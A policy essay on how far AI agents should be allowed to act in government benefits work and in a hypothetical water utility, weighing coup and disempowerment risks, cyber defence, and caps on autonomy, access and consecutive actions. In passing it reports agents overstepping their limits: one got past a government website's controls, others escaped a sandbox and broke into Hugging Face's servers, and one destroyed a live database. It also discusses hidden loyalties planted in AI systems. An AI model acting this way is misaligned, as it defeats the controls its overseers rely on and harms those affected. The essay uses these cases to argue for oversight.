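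Neither program chose its own subgoals, so the scandals can't show that an agent would choose bad ones. They do show that an automated error affects everyone whose case it fits, and that officials are a poor safeguard if they can't see the reasons for a decision or can't change it. Both lessons apply to agents. An agent could also make such errors harder to find, because it may use a different method for each claim. Robodebt used one formula for everyone, so a single test case could expose the whole scheme.

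### When a subgoal amounts to policy

Suppose a benefits department tells an agent to reduce its backlog as fast as possible. Simple claims take staff one hour each and complicated ones take five, so 1,000 hours of work will clear either 1,000 simple claims or 200 complicated ones. The agent would send the simple claims through first, so people with complicated claims, such as those with several illnesses, would wait longest. The agent would have set this order without a minister's decision, and the claimants who waited longest wouldn't know that it had.

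However, human officials also make policy this way. Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that the everyday choices of teachers, police officers and welfare workers effectively become public policy. But their choices differ, so a claimant who is treated badly at one office may do better at another. An agent could apply one unrecorded choice to the whole country overnight. We think this is a good reason to make the department set and publish its priorities, but not a good reason to keep agents out of work where the priorities are already settled.

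The line between policy and its application is also hard to draw. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* describes two tools at the US Administration for Children and Families that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. The president set that policy openly, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular grant breaches it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that AI agents can also write legislation. A legislature that votes on the text at least has a chance to reject it.

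The hypothetical water utility could run into the same problem during a drought. The cheapest way to keep the pressure up is for customers to use less water, so the utility's agent might schedule low pressure for one district every evening. That would be rationing, which is a decision for the utility's board or the regulator. Managers should therefore forbid the agent from treating districts differently except under a published rule.

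### Officials who can refuse an unlawful order

Societies often expect subordinates to question or refuse illegal orders, such as orders to harm civilians. An AI system can be designed to refuse some commands, but *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that people generally don't regard it as a moral agent that can answer for what it does. Replacing officials with agents could therefore remove a check on people who give orders.

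*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) takes this argument furthest. Leaders who seize power illegally have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and civil servants. If AI systems could do that work, a small group could seize power without them. The paper describes three ways this could happen: a leader could deploy systems that are openly loyal to him, somebody could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people use, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves.

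In the podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson distinguishes a military coup from an executive coup, in which a leader who already holds office removes the checks on his power. An executive coup is more relevant to an ordinary department, because the orders would come through the department's normal chain of command.

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose an unlawful plan needs 100 officials and each has a 2% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is

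$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

If copies of one model do all 100 jobs and respond alike, the chance of a refusal is only 2%. But real officials do not decide independently, and one refusal rarely stops a programme. Robodebt continued for years even though government lawyers had advised before it began that averaging income was unlawful. Human refusal is a weaker protection than it would seem if officials were assumed to act independently, at least against unlawful acts that look like routine administration.

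Another objection is that seizing a state this way would take systems far more reliable than today's agents, which still fail at many tasks that take a person a few hours. Agents could also refuse illegal orders more consistently than people do. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to design agents that reject illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. But somebody must decide what the law requires when lawyers disagree, and whoever controls the agent's configuration may be able to remove the refusals. An agent that wrongly refused a lawful order could also leave people without their benefits.

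One commenter in an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that some measures against coups could make it easier for AI systems themselves to take power, while others, such as more audits of models' actual goals, would reduce both risks. Keeping people in the positions that authorise force, detention or the loss of a livelihood seems a fairly light burden for a department to accept as a precaution, even if a coup is very unlikely.

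### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody tried to take it. States respond to their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and staff government offices. If machines become more competitive in each of these roles, the state needs citizens less and has less reason to serve them. The loss of control spreads between institutions, because companies that no longer need workers can also spend money on influencing laws. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could eventually become permanent.

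In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes the problem worse. People notice when they lose jobs or influence, and they organise, strike, vote and sue. He argues that a society would be unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Another objection is that leaders care about their own power and would ask for advice before giving that power away. Such caution would protect the leaders, though not necessarily anyone else, and competition may push them to hand over decisions faster than they would like.

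In October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If that is right, people may stop reviewing the software's decisions even though no one has judged that it no longer needs review.

But politicians also pushed back. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that at a congressional hearing on the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), Representative Nikki Budzinski objected that the department had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that software couldn't make up for the loss. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) adds that some staff had told her the tools produced incorrect information. These concerns are a reason to check whether an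 agency that promises human review will still employ the reviewers next year, though none of this is close to permanent disempowerment.

### What governments let agents do in 2025 and 2026

The US government's inventory of its AI uses for 2025 has 3,611 entries, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community, and it counts agents together with every other kind of AI. Its growth doesn't reliably show how fast agents are spreading. Global Government Forum puts the increase over 2024 at 105% and Brookings at 69%, and NASA went from 18 entries to 425 mainly because it changed what it reported.

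The details suggest that agents mostly assist staff. The US Department of Health and Human Services lists several tools that it calls "agentic", but over half of its AI uses were still at the pilot stage or earlier, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. In June 2026 the Social Security Administration's head of AI said that agents were ready for the agency's main work, but warned that they can do unexpected things. According to MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*, the tool he described in daily use was a chatbot that helps staff find the right policy document.

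Britain is building an agent that Anthropic says will guide the public through government processes, starting with jobseekers. Using it will be optional, and Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* reported that a pilot should begin later in 2026.

We found no official record of an open-ended agent with the power to decide a person's claim, but the inventory is weak evidence on this point. It labels 445 uses "high-impact", which brings them under federal safeguards, but Brookings found that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some required risk information. A use gets the label only if AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that this definition was extremely narrow. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler thought it would be easier to tell whether AI was part of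 the decision-making process at all. An agent that only prepares an official's file could go unlabelled, even if what it leaves out determines the result.

### Gathering a claimant's documents and deciding her claim

A woman applying for a disability benefit might have records at two hospitals, a former employer and a family doctor. An agent could ask each of them for her records, remind those who don't reply and tell her what is missing. An official would then decide whether she meets the legal test. The table divides the work more finely because some steps that look clerical can determine whether the claim succeeds.

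| Step | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Request records from the places she named | Agent | A mistaken request is usually easy to correct, provided she has consented |
| Sort and label the records | Agent | The originals remain available |
| Summarise the evidence | Agent drafts, official checks against the originals | An omission can lose her the claim |
| Close the file because a record is missing | Official | For her, this is the same as a refusal |
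| Weigh two doctors' conflicting opinions | Official | The law asks for judgement |
| Decide the claim and give reasons | Official | She needs someone with authority to answer for the decision |

The summary deserves the most care, because an official who reads nothing else can't correct what it omits. FedScoop reports that the VA's inspector general found 8,000 automated pension and fiduciary decisions or letters that omitted findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely.

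The agent must also stop if a hospital's website refuses its request, unlike the OpenAI agent in the Medicare case.

This division of work may keep much of the benefit. About 80% of the VA's 600,000 pending disability claims were waiting for evidence. An agent could shorten that wait without deciding any claims, although it can't speed up a hospital that is slow to reply. The VA says that a trained employee decides every disability claim, so its stated policy already divides the work in roughly this way.

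### Whether officials do any better

People who favour agents can fairly reply that officials are opaque, slow and biased too. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians who sought asylum at the Miami immigration court had an 88% chance of success with one judge and 5% with another. The judges gave reasons for their decisions, but an applicant could not have learned from those reasons how much the choice of judge mattered.

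Delay also does harm. The VA's automated decision support helped cut the average time for a claim from 141 days to 81, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). The department reported 94% accuracy when it counted each issue separately but 83% when it counted whole claims. We would expect that gap if each claim had three issues and the errors were independent, since $0.94^3 \approx 0.83$. A vendor that reports accuracy per issue can therefore make an agent look more reliable than claimants will find it.

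A lower error rate alone wouldn't settle whether a department should use an agent. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 5,000 of 100,000 claims and an agent wrongly refuses 3,000. If all of the agent's errors affect the 6,000 claimants with irregular work, half of that group loses benefits they are legally entitled to. On the other hand, errors with a shared cause are easier to correct once somebody finds it, because the department can search for every claim with the same feature and reopen them together.

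An agent would be a better choice than officials for deciding claims only if it made fewer wrongful refusals on the same cases and those refusals weren't concentrated on one group. Independent reviewers should judge those cases, because counting successful appeals misses wrongly refused claimants who give up. The agent's stated reasons would also have to be its real ones. A department can test this by changing the fact the agent says decided the claim and checking whether the result changes. Claimants would also need a quick appeal to an official with the time and authority to overrule the agent.

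## Comparing the agent with the alternatives

If the water utility's managers reject the agent, a person or another system must still decide which pumps to run, and that alternative will also have faults. Restricting the agent is justified only if the alternative does better after the managers count both the savings and the possible harm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to assess how much autonomy a system needs, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The utility could schedule its pumps with human operators, fixed automation, a narrow optimiser, an agent that only advises, or an agent that commands the pumps.

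### Five ways to schedule the pumps

*The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) describes a real utility whose operators use four pumps to fill two tanks with a maximum level of 10 metres. They keep at least 3 metres of water in the tanks for unexpected situations, which protects customers, and generally run each pump at most once a day, which protects the pumps. Neither habit minimises the electricity bill. AbdulGaffoor, in research at the University of Waterloo, argues that operators tend to run water systems conservatively and reactively, which wastes energy and water, and that they sometimes learn of a fault only when customers report it.

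Fixed automation, such as a controller that starts a pump when a tank runs low, needs no staff on shift and is easy to test. It does not account for tomorrow's weather, though a timer that favours night hours, when electricity is cheaper, can achieve part of the savings.

A narrow optimiser is software that calculates the cheapest pump schedule from a demand forecast, electricity prices and tank levels, within limits set by engineers. It can only choose schedules. It also needn't be expensive. *Practical real-time optimization for energy efficient water distribution systems operation* points out that most water utilities are small and lack the money and technical staff for sophisticated programs, and presents a method that runs on controllers most of them already own.

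An advisory agent can also read things that an optimiser can't, such as weather warnings, event listings and repair notes. But not all advice requires an agent. The learning system in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) only recommends pump settings to operators.

| Option | Main benefit | Likely failure | Can the utility undo it? |
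|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | They know about fires, repairs and local events | They waste energy and notice slow faults late | Usually, once they notice |
| Fixed automation | It works at any hour and engineers can test it | It repeats a bad setting, or wastes money when prices change | Yes, by restoring the old setting |
| Narrow optimiser | It lowers the electricity bill | A bad forecast or faulty sensor leads it to drain the tanks | Yes, if fixed controllers take over before the tanks run low |
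| Agent that advises | It can use written information and explain a draft schedule | Operators ignore good advice or accept bad advice | Yes, until somebody acts on the advice |
| Agent that acts | It can respond at 3 a.m. to a problem no engineer foresaw | It takes a step no engineer foresaw | A schedule, yes; a burst main or a fire without water, no |

### Measured savings

Most savings figures for software in daily use come from the companies that sell it. Derceto (2009) reported that its pump-scheduling software cut energy costs by 12.6% and energy use by 6.1% at East Bay MUD, a Californian utility. If those figures are right, about half of the cost saving came from buying electricity at cheaper times rather than from using less. According to Envirotec's *Energy management system boosts utility’s energy and environmental efficiency* (2023), SUEZ claimed that its software, which forecasts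 demand and helps operators run the pumps efficiently, cut energy use at Scottish Water by an average of 10%.

One project shows why such claims need an outside check. *Water Sector Energy Efficiency Through an Integrated Energy Management System* (Todd, Ula and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that gave operators at three Californian water agencies a live display of their electricity use, with an alarm when they approached the month's peak. The paper claims a 41% cut in peak demand at one agency, worth about $149,000 a year. The university that developed the system then hired a consultancy to verify the savings, but the consultants could reach no definitive conclusion. Some of the data suggested that demand fell after alarms, but interviews implied that the operators had done very little in response. All three agencies still valued the system. An advisory agent could run into the same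 problem, because good advice saves nothing if regulations or habit keep operators from following it.

The remedy for a high electricity bill may be equipment rather than software. The California Energy Commission (2024) reported that the benefits of a project to automate load shifting at the Irvine Ranch Water District came from installing a battery.

The evidence on language-model agents comes from simulation. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of running a standard test network: fixed rules, an optimiser trained on simulated operation, and the same optimiser given demand forecasts from an agent that read descriptions of local events.

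| Method | Pressure above upper limit | Pressure below lower limit | Energy per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 93.5% | 3.1% | 30.01 MWh |
| Optimiser | 19.6% | 17.7% | 2.96 MWh |
| Optimiser with the agent's forecasts | 7.6% | 15.0% | 0.85 MWh |

The agent's forecasts cut the optimiser's energy use by 71%. The fixed rules kept the pressure too high almost all the time and used 35 times as much energy as the best method, so they were probably a poor match for the network and easy to beat. However, they broke the lower pressure limit least often, and low pressure is more dangerous than high pressure for firefighting and water quality. No utility would accept a 15% violation rate to save electricity. The forecasting may also have been unusually easy, because ChatGPT-4o invented the agent's example events to match recorded demand.

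Even so, Wen and colleagues argue against letting a language model set the pumps directly, because it might propose physically impossible settings, get stuck on a mediocre schedule or take too long to answer. In their design, the agent supplies targets and the optimiser controls the pumps. A utility could treat this design as a sixth option, but it would still have to check the targets, since the optimiser will run the pumps to meet even a bad one.

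### Staff shortages and hard problems

The shortage of cybersecurity staff is a good argument for using agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the world is short of four to five million cybersecurity professionals. A small water utility may have none, and if it can't hire any, leaving the work to people is not a real alternative.

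The shortage is a weaker argument for letting an agent act, though. An agent that runs the pumps at night is most useful where nobody is on shift to correct it. Lazer and colleagues found that most deployed security agents help analysts do more rather than replace them, and that agents are still less reliable on new kinds of attack and ambiguous signals. A utility with two engineers might get more from an agent that sorts their alarms than from one they have to supervise.

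Supporters also argue that some control problems are too complex for fixed rules. Pump scheduling is a fair example. *Fast Pump Scheduling Method for Optimum Energy Cost* quotes a 2017 review of more than 200 publications, which concluded that the problems of optimising water networks "are far from being solved". It attributes this partly to the lack of any formulation that covers flow, water quality, risk and cost together. An agent would still face that difficulty, because it would have to fill in the aims that the engineers left out. The complexity is a reason to replace fixed rules with an optimiser or to ask an agent for suggestions. It is a reason to let an agent act only if the agent handles the unstated aims better than the operators do, and nobody seems to have tested that on a working network.

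### Cyber defence

Defending a utility's computers is the best candidate for an agent that acts, because delay can be as harmful as a mistake. *Towards the deployment of realistic autonomous cyber network defence* (Vyas, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) notes that defenders must counter every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. The security company Palo Alto Networks claims, as reported in POWER, that the fastest AI-assisted attacks go from first access to stealing data in 25 minutes, while the average organisation takes days to detect an intrusion.

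That comparison mainly supports faster detection. According to the same article, Amazon Web Services says its AI tools cut the time its engineers spend analysing logs from six hours to seven minutes. If a utility received an alert promptly and analysed its logs in seven minutes, a person would have about 18 minutes left to decide and act. Both numbers come from vendors, and neither describes an attack on pumps. The intruders who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 had been inside the utilities' networks for months, so an agent that could only read logs and raise an alarm might have helped a great deal.

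A wrong response can also cut service. Suppose $p$ is the probability that an alert is real, $D$ is the extra damage from waiting for a person, and $C$ is the damage from isolating a healthy system. Isolating it automatically is worthwhile if

$$pD > (1-p)\,C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{C+D}.$$

Real attacks are rare, so $p$, the probability that an alarm is real, is often small. If a utility records 100,000 harmless but unusual events in a year and the agent wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will raise 100 false alarms. If it also catches the year's one real attack, $p$ is 1 in 101, and automatic isolation is worthwhile only if waiting during a real attack would do more than 100 times as much damage as isolating needlessly. Cutting the link between the office and the pump controls for an hour might meet that test, because the stations can run on their local controllers. Shutting the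 pumps down would not, because a needless shutdown can cause much of the damage an attacker intends.

According to Lazer and colleagues, Knack and Burke reached a similar view in a 2024 paper for the Alan Turing Institute. They found that defensive agents can detect and contain threats quickly, but that irreversible actions need explicit limits on what the agent may do, logs that people can audit, and clear rules for when to involve a person. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) describe similar limits in current power grid practice. Automated defences typically act on the network, for example by blocking traffic, and are not allowed to operate physical switches or change a protective relay's logic without a person's authorisation.

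The opposing view is that people will soon be too slow to keep up. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) predicts a tipping point at which the limited number of human defenders can't respond at the required pace and scale. Frazer-Nash, an engineering company, led research for the UK defence ministry that aspired to "Full Auto" defence of military platforms, according to its *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2025). But as that programme entered its final year, the company described several of its concepts as ready to support human defenders, a more modest achievement. In *Towards Autonomous Cyber-Defence*, Cheah, Rimmer and colleagues consider full autonomy desirable but particularly challenging for operational technology, because that technology has physical effects.

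Yazdinejad and colleagues give the best example for the opposing view: a grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. A person can't approve that in time, but a language model can't deliberate that fast either, so the example supports fixed automation that engineers have tested in advance. An agent is more useful against attacks that unfold over minutes or hours, when there may be time to consult somebody. A fast attack at night on a utility with nobody on call is harder to plan for. In that case, giving the agent advance permission for a few reversible actions, such as cutting the office link, seems better than waiting until morning or letting it act without limits.

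These judgements could soon be out of date. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said autonomous cyber defence was still years away. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues date the first documented autonomous cyberattack to September 2025, but they consider the technical robustness needed for responsible use to be still underdeveloped. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

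### Scientist AI

Some researchers would prefer to build highly capable systems that don't act at all. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one such system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would model the world by generating theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would report the uncertainty in their outputs. The system would have no goals to pursue in the world, so it should have no reason to keep its access or avoid shutdown.

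A water utility could ask such a system how likely the tanks are to run dry under tomorrow's schedule. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm. The harness would block the action if the chance was too high.

One objection to a system that only answers questions is that users will turn it into an agent. An engineer could write a short program that queries the system for the pump setting that would most reduce the bill, applies the answer and repeats the process an hour later. Developers already build agents from language models this way. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that economic pressure favours this conversion, because a system that acts is worth more than one whose answers a person must carry out.

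The objection is stronger against Scientist AI as a plan for the whole world than as an option for one utility. Bengio and colleagues can't control what every buyer builds, but a utility controls its own harness and can refuse to connect the system to the pumps. But the system may still become an agent in practice, without any new software, if operators get used to accepting every recommendation. Even with the engineer's short program, the system would lack one danger of an ordinary agent, provided its answers were honest predictions rather than attempts to steer the user. Researchers don't yet know whether training can produce a very capable system with that property, so for now the managers can't choose Scientist AI. An optimiser already offers some of the same protection for a single task.

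### Rivals, attackers and unapproved tools

Critics of restriction correctly point out that attackers won't observe it, and attackers' tools may improve fast. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) warns that systems able to automate months-long attack campaigns could arrive within years if progress continues. That is a good reason to let agents search for weaknesses and watch the network, but not to let one schedule the pumps, because scheduling does nothing to stop an intruder. An agent with the authority to command 40 stations may even help an intruder by adding another system to hijack.

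The strength of the argument that an organisation will fall behind its rivals if it bans agents depends on the business. A software company that bans agents may lose customers to one that doesn't, but households can't usually switch to another water company. Utilities instead face pressure from owners and regulators who compare their costs with those of neighbouring utilities. The argument is stronger for electricity traders, who compete from minute to minute.

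The other objection is that staff who can't have an approved agent will use an unapproved one. An engineer might paste the network's plans into a public chatbot, or install an agent on a laptop that can also reach the control network. The managers would then face the risk without having logs of what happened. POWER reports that the security company CrowdStrike discovered more than 1,800 AI applications across its customers' systems, many without the security team's approval. This is the only figure found on the scale of the problem, and it is weak evidence because it doesn't show how many of the applications were agents or whether any ban had led staff to use them.

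Restricting agents could still plausibly push staff to use outside AI services. This is a stronger argument against a total ban than against a partial restriction, because an approved agent that can read data and draft schedules would remove much of the temptation. The utility can check whether this happens by comparing traffic to outside AI services before and after the rule takes effect.

### What the agent adds at the water utility

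The managers should compare the acting agent with their next best option rather than with doing nothing. Derceto valued its saving at East Bay MUD at $391,000 a year in a system that served 660,000 people, or about 59 cents a person. At the same rate, an optimiser would save the hypothetical utility, with its 500,000 customers, about $300,000 a year. Suppose the agent's vendor promises $350,000. The agent then adds $50,000, not $350,000. If a serious failure, such as a large fire while the tanks are empty, would cost $5 million, the agent loses its whole advantage once it raises the yearly chance of that failure by

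$$\frac{50{,}000}{5{,}000{,}000} = 1\%.$$

No vendor has published evidence precise enough to rule out an increase that small. Based on these figures, the managers should buy the optimiser, keep the fixed controllers as a backup, and use an agent to read weather warnings and repair notes and suggest changes to the operators. The answer could change if the agent prevented costly failures as well as saving electricity, for example by finding leaks that operators miss, although it could report those leaks without controlling any pumps.

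## Choosing the form of the restriction and knowing the present rules

The cost comparison favoured an optimiser to schedule the hypothetical water utility's pumps and an agent that only offers the operators suggestions. The managers now need a written rule that keeps the agent in that role after the next software update or change of staff. To be usable, the rule must refer to something an outsider can check. A ban on "highly autonomous AI" would fail because the vendor could claim that its agent isn't highly autonomous and nobody could prove otherwise. The managers also have to find out which laws and official advice already apply to them, so that their own rule doesn't permit something a regulator forbids.

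### Five bases for a restriction

A restriction can be based on the model's capability, the agent's autonomy, its function, its access, or the number of actions it may take in a row.

| Basis | What it catches | What it misses | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Models strong enough to do great harm in the wrong hands | A weak model that controls the pumps | Developers' training records and tests before release |
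| Autonomy level | Agents that act without a person | Harmful actions that a person approves without reading | The harness's configuration and logs |
| Function | Any software in a dangerous job | An agent that strays from its job | Compare the logs with a list of approved uses |
| Access | Every command the agent has no means to send | Bad advice, and bad commands within the permitted access | Attempt forbidden actions from the agent's account |
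| Length of action sequence | Long runs that nobody supervises | A single harmful action | Count the actions in the log |

### Limits on the model's capability

Governments often start with the model, since they can examine a few large developers more easily than thousands of users. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, cites a common estimate of this number, $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so

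$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{25}.$$

That is more than three times the threshold, which therefore puts a 2024 model in the same class as today's strongest.

Osogami objects that the threshold doesn't count the computation agents do while working on a task, which now gives them much of their reasoning ability. Limiting that computation instead would be difficult because agents can save results for later or pass them to other agents, so it is unclear where one run ends and the next begins.

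Governments could also test models directly. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, the American AI Security Act, a bill in Congress, would have the US National Security Agency check whether a powerful new model could launch a cyberattack or help build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 more. A model could pass that review and still run a water network badly, and a small model that could do the same damage might never be reviewed.

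Restrictions on models also affect many users at once. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that export controls from the US Commerce Department temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models around June 2026. Such a block applies whether a customer wants the model to command pumps or to summarise repair notes. We think a utility should use capability mainly as a trigger for testing, by retesting an agent whenever its model changes.

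### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would restrict agents by their autonomy. Their scale has five levels, which depend on how much of the program the model controls:

- A simple processor produces text that has no effect on what the program does next.
- A router chooses between paths that a developer wrote.
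- A tool-calling system chooses which function to run and what input to give it.
- A multi-step agent also decides whether to continue and what to do next.
- A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news, and sorted them under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value, they considered how the risks and benefits change as the model takes more control. Some benefits grow, including efficiency and the amount of help a user gets, but so do the risks to safety, security and privacy. Mitchell and colleagues consider the safety risks the most serious because they can cost lives.

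Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at the top level because developers still control the code at the other four and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. At the top level, an agent writes and runs its own code, so it can create a breach that no developer foresaw. They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify giving up that kind of check. They argue that even human-level AI, which some people hope could solve problems such as climate change, should remain under some human control.

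The main weakness is the definition of a fully autonomous agent. Mitchell and colleagues want to rule out agents that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". If an isolated test environment counts as a constraint, very few commercial agents are fully autonomous and the ban would change little. If it doesn't count, the ban would cover ordinary coding assistants that can't affect anything outside their own workspace, while an agent that commands 40 pumping stations through one fixed tool would remain legal. Another weakness is that the paper surveys arguments without measuring how often agents at each level cause harm.

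Later events have supported part of the argument, though. Seventeen months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, where Mitchell and her co-authors worked. An intended constraint may not hold against an agent that can write its own programs. A utility can refuse to give its agent a tool that runs arbitrary code, and it can do so without taking a position on what anyone should develop.

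Any rule that mentions an autonomy level also has to name the scale. An agent that writes and runs its own analysis programs while an engineer edits its plan is at level 2 of the five that Feng and colleagues based on the user's role, but at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. An agent that runs the pumps all night through a single "set pump" tool is at Feng's top level but only at Mitchell's fourth. A rule of "nothing above level 4" would therefore permit only the first agent under Feng's scale and only the second under Mitchell's.

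### A cap on consecutive actions

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes regulating agents by how many actions they take before a person steps in. If there is enough evidence that every sequence of up to $T-1$ actions carries very low risk, a regulator could allow sequences of $T$ actions. The limit would rise gradually as evidence accumulated. An agent that reached the limit before finishing would have to consult a person and continue only under close supervision.

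Developers or operators would send the regulator a list of the actions the agent may take, the proposed limit with an explanation of how they count actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. They could leave steps with no outside effect, such as the model's intermediate reasoning, out of the count. When several agents work together, the limit would apply to all their actions combined.

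Applying a cap doesn't require observing the whole environment, because anyone with a reliable log can count actions. Other methods judge an action by the situation in which the agent takes it. Osogami argues that this is impractical in the open world, where an agent sees only a small part of its environment. He is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe rather than local failures, but a utility could use the same rule.

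In a utility, however, the situation matters too much to ignore. If a repair crew has already closed one valve on a looped main, an agent can cut off a district with a single action, closing the other valve. Osogami's proposal requires a sequence of actions to be acceptable from any normal starting point. He suggests that the starting point may matter little in practice, because some processes settle into the same long-run pattern wherever they begin, as a deck of cards does after enough shuffling. He concedes that real environments rarely behave this way, and a water network with a burst main does not return to normal on its own.

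Each added step also makes the regulator extrapolate further from its evidence. If an agent can choose among 10 actions at each step, raising the limit by one step allows ten times as many sequences as the regulator had evidence about.

A developer could also make the count meaningless by treating "run this program" as one action, which would let an agent send a thousand pump commands while using only one action of its allowance. Osogami considers an agent not ready for use if its possible actions are so open-ended that nobody can establish that each one is safe. This would exclude most agents that run their own code, so his proposal is close to the line that Mitchell and colleagues draw. He leaves some problems unsolved, such as how to count the actions of agents that cooperate by chance and how to make sure an agent stops at its limit.

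A cap is still a backup safeguard that is easy to add. If the water utility's agent sent one command to each of its 40 stations every hour, a cap of 40 commands would bring in an operator every hour, and a cap of 960 would do so once a day. A cap would not prevent a pressure surge, which takes seconds, but it could catch an agent that keeps trying new ways around an obstacle, as several did in 2026. The harness should count the commands. Osogami suggests that the agent could track its own actions and shut itself down, but an agent that is already ignoring its other limits may ignore this one too.

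### Function and access together

A restriction by function names a job, such as chemical dosing or deciding benefit claims, and applies to any software that does it. This matches how harm arises in infrastructure, and managers can explain it to staff in a sentence. But whether the restriction applies depends on how someone describes the job. The "principal basis" test in the US federal rules, for example, lets a department keep an influential tool out of the high-impact category by describing it as support. An agent can also act outside the job it was given. The OpenAI agent that got past a government website's controls was only supposed to be looking for statistics.

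Access limits work even when the agent ignores its instructions, and one would have saved the live database at PocketOS. They are also the easiest of the five forms of restriction to verify, since an engineer can log in as the agent and try to start a pump. But an agent with no access to the equipment can still cause harm if operators follow its bad recommendation.

We think a utility should base how strict a restriction is on the agent's function, and enforce it by limiting the agent's access. An autonomy limit and a cap on actions can cover some of what the access limits miss. The same combination suits a government department, where the dangerous access is usually the ability to change a record, close a file or send a letter in the department's name.

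### Voluntary guidance

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. The advice is voluntary. The agencies expect agents to be useful for repetitive, well-defined work, but an open-ended agent's work is by definition not well defined. They also suggest that organisations consider dropping low-value tasks instead of automating them.

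The guidance is less absolute than its headline. It also recommends that high-stakes actions need agreement among several agents and a person's approval, which would be unnecessary if agents never did anything risky. An operator could reasonably read it as a strong default with an exception that is hard to meet. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies clearly rank resilience, reversibility and containing risk above efficiency, so a proposal whose only benefit is a lower electricity bill starts at a disadvantage.

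The May guidance concerns office IT and refers readers to another document for operational technology (OT), CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Nine agencies from seven countries published that document in December 2025, and it is also voluntary. Its most direct statement on language models is that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT, because they can be unreliable and invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means physical safety, such as protecting people and property from a failure at a dam or treatment plant.

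The nine agencies use the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into levels, to describe where different kinds of AI usually fit. Level 0 has the sensors and motors, level 1 the local controllers, level 2 the control screens, level 3 the systems that supervise a whole site, and levels 4 and 5 the business network. Predictive machine learning typically works at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data the operator has exported from the equipment side.

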